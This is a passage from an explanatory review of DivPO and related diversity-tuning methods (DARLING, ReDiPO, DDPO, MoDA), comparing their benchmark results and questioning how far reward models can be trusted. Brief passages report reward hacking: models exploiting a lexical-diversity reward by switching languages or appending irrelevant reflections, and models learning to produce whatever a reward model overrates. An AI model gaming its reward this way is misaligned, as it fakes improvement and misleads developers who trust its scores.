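| Probability | 0.2 | 44.4 | 75.9% |
| Language-model judge | 0.3 | 42.3 | 71.7% |

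At higher levels of variety, the probability criterion did best. It reached 54.3 unique words with a win rate of 67.7%, while the word-frequency criterion reached 55.3 only at ρ = 0.5, with a win rate of 55.0%.

In one published example, for the title "The Eyes of the World", DPO's 16 lists contained 31 different words, with "witness" in 11 lists and "global" in 10. DivPO's lists contained 58 different words, none of them in more than five lists, and the mean reward was the same. But the new words include "enigmatic", "mystical" and "inscrutable", which would all suit much the same story.

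### From keywords to paragraphs

DivPO's diversity gain was smaller in stories written from the keywords than in the keywords themselves. At ρ = 0.3, the gain over DPO was 74.6% in unique keywords but 15% in unique words across the paragraphs, and the reward fell from 0.1638 to 0.1600. The gain was 6% over paragraphs written from the starting model's keywords. Paragraphs have no fixed length, so longer stories could account for some of these gains.

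A smaller gain makes sense, because five words are a small part of a paragraph and the same untuned model wrote the rest. The experiment therefore tests whether varied keywords lead to varied stories, not what a model trained with DivPO on whole stories would write.

In the published samples for the title "The City of Lost Sounds", two of the first four DivPO stories and one DPO story open with "In the City of Lost Sounds, the air was alive with". The DivPO stories also contain odd phrases such as "luminesce interventions" and "Echter harmonies". Unusual keywords seem to have pushed the model towards strange vocabulary without changing its usual phrasing, though a handful of samples is too few to tell how common this is.

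### General instructions

The third experiment covers ordinary requests, so it is closest to how developers use preference tuning. The researchers tested the models on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a language model compares each answer with a baseline model's answer.

At ρ = 0.4, DivPO used 46.2% more unique words than DPO and had a win rate of 42.29%, compared with DPO's 41.30%. The headline "2.4%" improvement in win rate is the relative increase. The difference is 0.99 percentage points, which is smaller than the reported standard error of 1.46. If both win rates have an error of that size and the errors are independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −3 to +5 points, so DivPO may have been slightly better or worse than DPO. The result is still encouraging because DivPO greatly increased variety without a clear loss in quality.

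Length complicates such comparisons because GPT-4 tends to favour longer answers when acting as a judge, as *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) notes. AlpacaEval 2.0 therefore offers a length-controlled win rate. *RainbowPO* (2024) explains that the benchmark fits a logistic regression to the judge's preferences, with the difference in length as one input, and then removes the effect of length. The correction raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers, from 0.93 to 0.98. It can still go wrong for a model that rarely gives short answers, or rarely gives long ones, because the regression then has too little data to separate length from quality.

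Lanchantin and colleagues also varied the pool size $N$, and these runs suggest that length does not explain most of the extra variety. With $N$ = 32 and ρ = 0.4, DivPO's answers averaged 296 words, 4% more than DPO's 284, while unique words rose by 43%. The evidence is less clear at ρ = 0.5, where DivPO's answers were 7% longer than DPO's in these runs but about twice as long in the main experiment.

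### What happens with larger pools

Each cell in the table gives the number of unique words, followed by the mean reward from ArmoRM.

| Model | N = 16 | N = 32 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1,116 / 0.1803 | 1,110 / 0.1792 | 1,121 / 0.1791 |
| DivPO, ρ = 0.1 | 1,248 / 0.1814 | 1,321 / 0.1801 | 1,326 / 0.1798 |
| DivPO, ρ = 0.2 | 1,325 / 0.1804 | 1,329 / 0.1794 | 1,481 / 0.1790 |
| DivPO, ρ = 0.3 | 1,460 / 0.1794 | 1,479 / 0.1780 | 1,760 / 0.1698 |
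| DivPO, ρ = 0.4 | 1,608 / 0.1764 | 1,585 / 0.1776 | 1,966 / 0.1442 |
| DivPO, ρ = 0.5 | 1,788 / 0.1699 | 2,003 / 0.1620 | 2,501 / 0.1244 |

The row for ρ = 0.2 is probably the best evidence for DivPO in the paper. At all three pool sizes, DivPO's reward was practically equal to DPO's, and its answers had 19% to 32% more unique words. Their average length was within 4% of DPO's.

Higher thresholds were much riskier for quality. At ρ = 0.4, the setting behind the headline result, DivPO's reward was only slightly below DPO's with $N$ = 32 responses per prompt, but with 64 it dropped to 0.1442, against 0.1791 for DPO. For variety, the results support Lanchantin and colleagues' conclusion that DivPO is robust to changes in $N$ and outperforms DPO at every value, but for quality they support it only at low thresholds.

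A larger pool probably hurts for two reasons. It is more likely to contain an outlier with a very low reward, which lets weaker responses into the chosen set. It also gives the selection rule more candidates, so the least probable one will tend to be more unusual. A developer who enlarges the pool to find rarer good answers will therefore probably need to lower ρ.

### How far to trust the quality scores

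Most of these quality figures come from ArmoRM, which Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. It is a version of Llama-3 8B that predicts 19 ratings, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, and combines them with weights that depend on the prompt. To counter the bias towards long answers, its developers subtract a multiple of the verbosity rating from each of the other ratings. They choose each multiple so that the adjusted rating no longer correlates with verbosity on a reference dataset.

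Zero is an arbitrary point on the reward scale, so percentage changes in reward mean little. Lanchantin and colleagues report that quality in the keyword task is 6.4% lower with ρ = 0.3 than with DPO. The fall in win rate from 83.5% to 67.7% gives a better idea of the size of the drop.

For the story keywords, ArmoRM both selected the training pairs and scored the results. A model trained this way can learn to produce whatever ArmoRM overrates, which would raise its score even if its writing did not improve. DPO has the same problem, perhaps more so, since it always trains on the highest-scoring response, so it is hard to know which method the overlap favours. The AlpacaEval win rates avoid this problem because they come from a different judge.

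ArmoRM is also a mediocre judge of fiction. In *StoryAlign*, Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested reward models on 1,133 sets of four stories, each with a preferred story that people had checked. ArmoRM picked the preferred story 49.7% of the time, and 48.8% where creativity was the deciding factor. Guessing would give 25%. ArmoRM did better than the other existing reward models in the test but worse than GPT-4o, which scored 66.3%.

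Other studies found similar weaknesses in related reward models. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), from ByteDance Seed and M-A-P, tested reward models on pairs of creative texts matched for length and correctness. Models that output a single score agreed with human annotators only 52.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. ArmoRM also outputs a single score, but it was not tested. In *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025), a reward model ranked 64 generated stories for each of 40 prompts. Crowd workers then compared its top-ranked story with its bottom-ranked one, and disagreed with the model about 40% of the time.

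Reward model errors matter more for DivPO than for DPO, because DivPO often trains on pairs whose rewards are closer together than those of the best and worst responses. If a reward model often misranks the best and worst responses, it will probably misrank these closer pairs more often.

Lanchantin and colleagues did not ask people to rate the outputs, so it is unknown whether readers would find DivPO's stories as good as DPO's or notice that they are more varied. Such a study would not be simple to run, because in earlier work cited by Shaib and colleagues, people tended to confuse the diversity of a set of texts with its quality and found it hard to separate variety in wording from variety in content.

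## How has DivPO done in other researchers' tests?

At least three later papers have used DivPO as a baseline for a new method, and their results differ. In two of them, models tuned with DivPO gave about as many different answers as before tuning, or fewer. In the third, DivPO made the answers more varied. Wherever researchers also tuned a model for quality alone, the DivPO model's answers were at least as varied as that model's.

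### Measuring differences in meaning

Lanchantin and colleagues measured variety in wording. The later papers also measured variety in meaning, mostly in one of two ways.

NoveltyBench, a benchmark that Yiming Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, counts *distinct answers*. A model answers each prompt several times, usually ten, and a classifier trained on human judgements groups the answers that mean essentially the same thing. The score is the average number of groups per prompt, which ranges from 1 to 10 when there are ten answers.

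Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026), in *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*, give the example of the prompt "Name one style of combat sports". Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct answered boxing eight times, karate once and judo once. After DPO, it answered boxing all ten times. After DivPO, it answered boxing eight times, judo once and Brazilian jiu-jitsu once, giving three distinct answers, as many as the original model.

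In fiction, it is harder to say whether two answers are different. When the researchers asked Qwen3-4B to invent a monster for a game, its ten answers contained eight different names after DPO and six after DivPO. Nearly all the monsters were spirits of lost children, with names such as Glimmermaw and Glimmerwraith. The classifier also makes mistakes. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, found that it agreed with human judgements on 79% of pairs it had not seen in training.

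*SBERT diversity* has no groups. Like the semantic measure in the Olmo 3 study, it is the average distance between pairs of answers, here using a vector $e_i$ that a model called Sentence-BERT produces for each of $K$ answers:

$$D_{\text{SBERT}} = \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left(1 - \cos(e_i, e_j)\right)$$

The score is 0 when all the vectors point the same way. It has no cut-off, so ten paraphrases of one answer can raise it a little, although they would count as one distinct answer. A single outlier can raise it too. Nine identical answers and one at distance 0.9 from the rest score 0.18, the same as ten answers that are all 0.18 apart.

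Nonsense scores well on this measure. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trained one model with a reward for diversity and none for quality. Its SBERT score reached 0.993, but its average accuracy on standard tests fell to 10.7% when it answered in the mode meant for varied output.

### DARLING: rewarding differences in meaning

Li and colleagues' method, DARLING, brings diversity into Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the kind of reinforcement learning that DivPO's pairs do not fit. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Three of DARLING's eight authors, including Lanchantin, also worked on DivPO.

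DARLING uses a classifier to group the responses by meaning. Each response gets a diversity score equal to the share of the other responses that differ from it, and the method multiplies this score by the quality reward. If two of four jokes about programming make the same pun on "bug" and the other two are unlike any of the rest, the two with the pun each score 2/3 and the others score 1. At equal quality, the jokes that share a pun get a lower reward.

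The researchers trained Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The table gives distinct answers on NoveltyBench and the share of four-word sequences that were distinct. It also gives two measures of quality, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 and the EQ-Bench creative writing rating.

| Model | Distinct answers | Distinct four-word sequences | AlpacaEval 2.0 | EQ-Bench |
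|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.28 | 93.9% | 31.9% | 636 |
| GRPO, quality only | 2.08 | 92.8% | 48.7% | 659 |
| DivPO | 4.34 | 94.1% | 43.5% | 639 |
| DARLING | 5.49 | 96.0% | 55.2% | 905 |

DivPO kept 82% of the starting model's distinct answers, while GRPO kept 39%, but DivPO improved quality less. It is unclear how much of this difference comes from DivPO's choice of pairs, because the comparison has no ordinary DPO model and GRPO differs from DPO in other ways.

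DivPO's lexical diversity score rose slightly, although its number of distinct answers fell by almost a fifth. The score is not very sensitive, however, since GRPO's fell by only 1.1 points while its number of distinct answers fell by three fifths.

A variant of DARLING provides a better comparison between rewarding varied wording and rewarding varied meaning. When Li and colleagues replaced the classifier with a score for unusual four-word sequences, quality stayed about the same but the number of distinct answers fell from 5.49 to 3.59. In mathematics, models trained on the lexical score learned to exploit it by switching languages or adding irrelevant reflections after the answer. DivPO's probability and word-frequency criteria also depend on wording, so they may have a similar weakness. Li and colleagues do not state which criterion, threshold or pool size they used for DivPO.

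DARLING's lead over DivPO also depends on leaving out a step of GRPO. GRPO normally divides each response's advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which magnifies small differences that may be noise. With this step restored, the same semantic reward gave only 3.35 distinct answers, fewer than DivPO.

NoveltyBench may also favour DARLING, because DARLING's classifier and the benchmark's were trained on the same human annotations. This overlap cannot explain DARLING's large lead on EQ-Bench, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged the writing.

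### ReDiPO: adding answers from the base model

Samuel and colleagues argue that post-training can remove valid answers from a model's output, so that choosing among the model's responses cannot bring them back. Their method, ReDiPO, therefore samples 16 responses from the base model and 16 from the instruct model. The instruct model then rewrites the base model's responses in its own style, with the aim of keeping their content. After filtering out unsafe and poor responses, ReDiPO pairs responses with similar rewards. In each pair, the chosen response is the one further from its nearest neighbour in the pool. Training uses the ordinary DPO loss.

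Unlike DivPO's general rule, this allows a good answer to be the rejected response only because it resembles another answer. In the earlier worked example, ReDiPO could pair the rare good response D against the common good response A. DivPO did something similar only in the persona experiment, where it greatly increased variety.

The researchers tested three models on 100 NoveltyBench prompts. The table gives distinct answers out of ten, with 95% confidence intervals.

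| Model | Instruct model | DPO | DivPO | ReDiPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.56 ± 0.39 | 2.56 ± 0.35 | 2.57 ± 0.34 | 6.00 ± 0.50 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 5.57 ± 0.58 | 5.17 ± 0.58 | 5.23 ± 0.53 | 7.43 ± 0.47 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 5.16 ± 0.55 | 3.67 ± 0.50 | 4.97 ± 0.55 | 7.42 ± 0.52 |

DivPO changed the number of distinct answers by 0%, −6% and −4% relative to the three instruct models. These changes are small compared with the intervals, so DivPO may have had no effect on variety. On Llama, it did much better than DPO, which lost 29% of the distinct answers. On the other two models, DPO lost few or none, so DivPO had little room to improve on it.

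Samuel and colleagues tested a modified version of the original method. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. To measure how unusual each response was, they divided its log-probability by its length, then kept the highest-ranked pairs. For each model, they trained every method for the same number of steps. Each result comes from a single training run, and the intervals come from resampling the test results, so they do not include variation between training runs.

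On Llama, DivPO also made the model worse at following precise instructions. Its score on IFEval, which uses programs to check requirements such as a minimum number of sentences, fell from 0.743 to 0.604. DPO's score fell to 0.645, and the intervals for DPO and DivPO overlap, so DivPO's pair selection may not be the main cause. DivPO's answers on this test averaged 411 words, versus 264 for the instruct model's, which could have led it to break length limits. On Qwen and OLMo, DivPO's IFEval scores were slightly higher than the instruct models'.

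DivPO preserved safety better than DPO on Llama. The instruct model complied with 22.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a safety test. The rate rose to 25.0% after DivPO and 36.7% after DPO.

The researchers also tried a method that takes much less compute than DivPO, using system prompts to ask the instruct models for uncommon or original answers. Qwen gave 3.75 distinct answers, OLMo 6.34 and Llama 5.21, all more than with DivPO, although the paper does not report the quality of these answers.

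### Can DivPO recover answers that its pool lacks?

Song (2026) makes the general point in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* that preference tuning acts only on sampled responses, so how developers sample them limits what a model can learn. Base models are a promising source of additional candidate responses, since the three that Samuel and colleagues tested gave between 8.2 and 8.8 distinct answers out of ten.

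It is less clear whether missing candidates explain DivPO's results. On OLMo, training on random pairs from ReDiPO's filtered pool gave 5.76 distinct answers, barely more than the instruct model's 5.57. The full method gave 7.43, so adding base-model answers was not enough without a good rule for choosing pairs. The researchers did not test their rule on answers from the instruct model alone, which would have shown how much the extra candidates mattered. They also do not say whether DivPO's pool included the rewritten answers.

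In the combat sports example, the instruct model or DivPO also produced most of ReDiPO's answers, though rarely. ReDiPO's ten answers included wrestling, judo, Brazilian jiu-jitsu and karate as well as boxing. The instruct model also produced judo and karate, and DivPO produced Brazilian jiu-jitsu. Only wrestling was absent from both sets, and a larger sample might well have included it.

One of the researchers checked 30 rewritten answers for each model and found that 9 of Qwen's had lost the topic of the original, compared with 4 of Llama's and 2 of OLMo's. Several of Qwen's base responses were empty or incoherent, so the instruct model had nothing to preserve in them. Yet Qwen gained the most from ReDiPO, which suggests that some of its new variety did not depend on recovering the base model's answers.

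Models can also become more varied by training on their own responses. DARLING raised Llama 3.3-70B-Instruct's number of distinct answers from 2.95 to 4.26 without using a base model, and DivPO's persona models produced many more names than the model they started from. Training on some prompts may teach a model to spread its probability more widely on others. So although missing candidates do limit DivPO, the experiments don't show that it had reached that limit.

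Human-written answers are another source of candidates. Diversified DPO (DDPO), which Chung and colleagues introduced in 2025 for creative writing, gives more weight to training pairs whose chosen response is unusual. Samuel and colleagues compared it with ReDiPO on Qwen3-4B, using 5,500 of DDPO's prompts, and trained DDPO on the human-written responses to those prompts.

| Method | Distinct answers | IFEval | Harmful requests answered |
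|---|---|---|---|
| DDPO | 6.83 ± 0.53 | 0.566 | 29.6% |
| ReDiPO | 5.88 ± 0.42 | 0.817 | 7.5% |

DDPO produced more varied output but was much worse at following instructions and refusing harmful requests. The researchers did not test DivPO on these prompts, so the comparison does not show whether DivPO or DDPO is better for fiction.

### MoDA: a better result for DivPO

*Forty Shades of Blue* introduces MoDA, a reinforcement-learning method that gives the model a numbered role, such as "You are role 3". During training, the model answers each prompt under six roles. Each response earns a reward for its distance from the nearest of the other five, but only if its quality passes a threshold based on the starting model's answers. Users can ask for answers under several roles when they want variety, or omit the role when they want a single answer.

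The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 8,000 general instructions and 2,000 open-ended questions. They measured variety on four sets of tasks covering open-ended questions, creative writing and scientific ideas. They measured capability on seven standard tests. In the "thinking" setting, the model reasons before it answers.

| Setting | Model | SBERT diversity | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking off | Starting model | 0.164 | 62.9% |
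| Thinking off | DivPO | 0.271 | 66.2% |
| Thinking off | MoDA | 0.419 | 73.2% |
| Thinking on | Starting model | 0.174 | 75.8% |
| Thinking on | DivPO | 0.218 | 71.7% |
| Thinking on | MoDA | 0.695 | 76.8% |

With thinking off, DivPO raised SBERT diversity by 65%, with gains on all four sets of tasks. The researchers used role numbers when testing the trained models, but these probably contributed little to the gains. Adding them to the starting model raised its score on the open-ended questions only from 0.132 to 0.145, while DivPO scored 0.274.

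The rise in average capability came almost entirely from two multiple-choice tests. The score rose from 48.4% to 62.8% on HellaSwag, which tests common sense, and from 22.2% to 37.7% on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. Scores on the other five tests fell by 1.3 points on average, with mathematics dropping from 84.5% to 80.5%. The starting model scored far higher on both multiple-choice tests when thinking was turned on, so DivPO may have helped it give answers in the expected form rather than taught it anything new.

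With thinking turned on, DivPO improved variety by only 25% and reduced capability by 4.1 points. Its scores on HellaSwag and TruthfulQA fell this time, as did its mathematics score.

### Why the results differ

The choice of measure probably explains part of the disagreement. *Forty Shades of Blue* does not report NoveltyBench's count of distinct answers, but it does include a classifier that estimates whether two answers differ in concept. With thinking off, DivPO raised the classifier score by 6%, from 0.427 to 0.453, and SBERT diversity by 65%. The two scales are not equivalent, and even MoDA reached only 0.482 on the classifier. Still, DivPO could have increased the SBERT distance between answers without often making them differ in concept.

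The starting model's lack of variety does not explain the difference. DivPO did not help in Samuel and colleagues' test, even though Qwen3-4B started with only 2.56 distinct answers and had plenty of room to improve. The prompts are not an obvious explanation either, because that test used questions, brainstorming and creative writing for training. LoRA may have limited DivPO, although ReDiPO achieved large gains with LoRA and the same number of steps.

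The reward threshold, ρ, may matter more. In the original keyword experiment, changing it took DivPO from less variety than DPO to more than twice DPO's variety. None of the three later papers reports which threshold it used or shows results for several. Low variety in their results could therefore be due to a cautious threshold, and a loss of quality to one that was too permissive.

The researchers in all three papers were also comparing DivPO with a method of their own, which gave them more reason to tune theirs carefully than to tune DivPO. This is less of a concern with DARLING because some of DivPO's authors worked on it. But Li and colleagues and Samuel and colleagues each include an author of NoveltyBench, the benchmark on which their methods did well.

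DARLING beat DivPO on every measure in Li and colleagues' experiment, but did much worse when other researchers tested it. In *Forty Shades of Blue*, with thinking off, DARLING scored 0.229 for SBERT diversity and 62.7% for capability when trained on WildChat prompts, as in its original recipe. Both scores were below DivPO's. With that paper's own training prompts, DARLING's diversity rose to 0.312, above DivPO's, but its capability fell to 57.9%. The two experiments also used different models.
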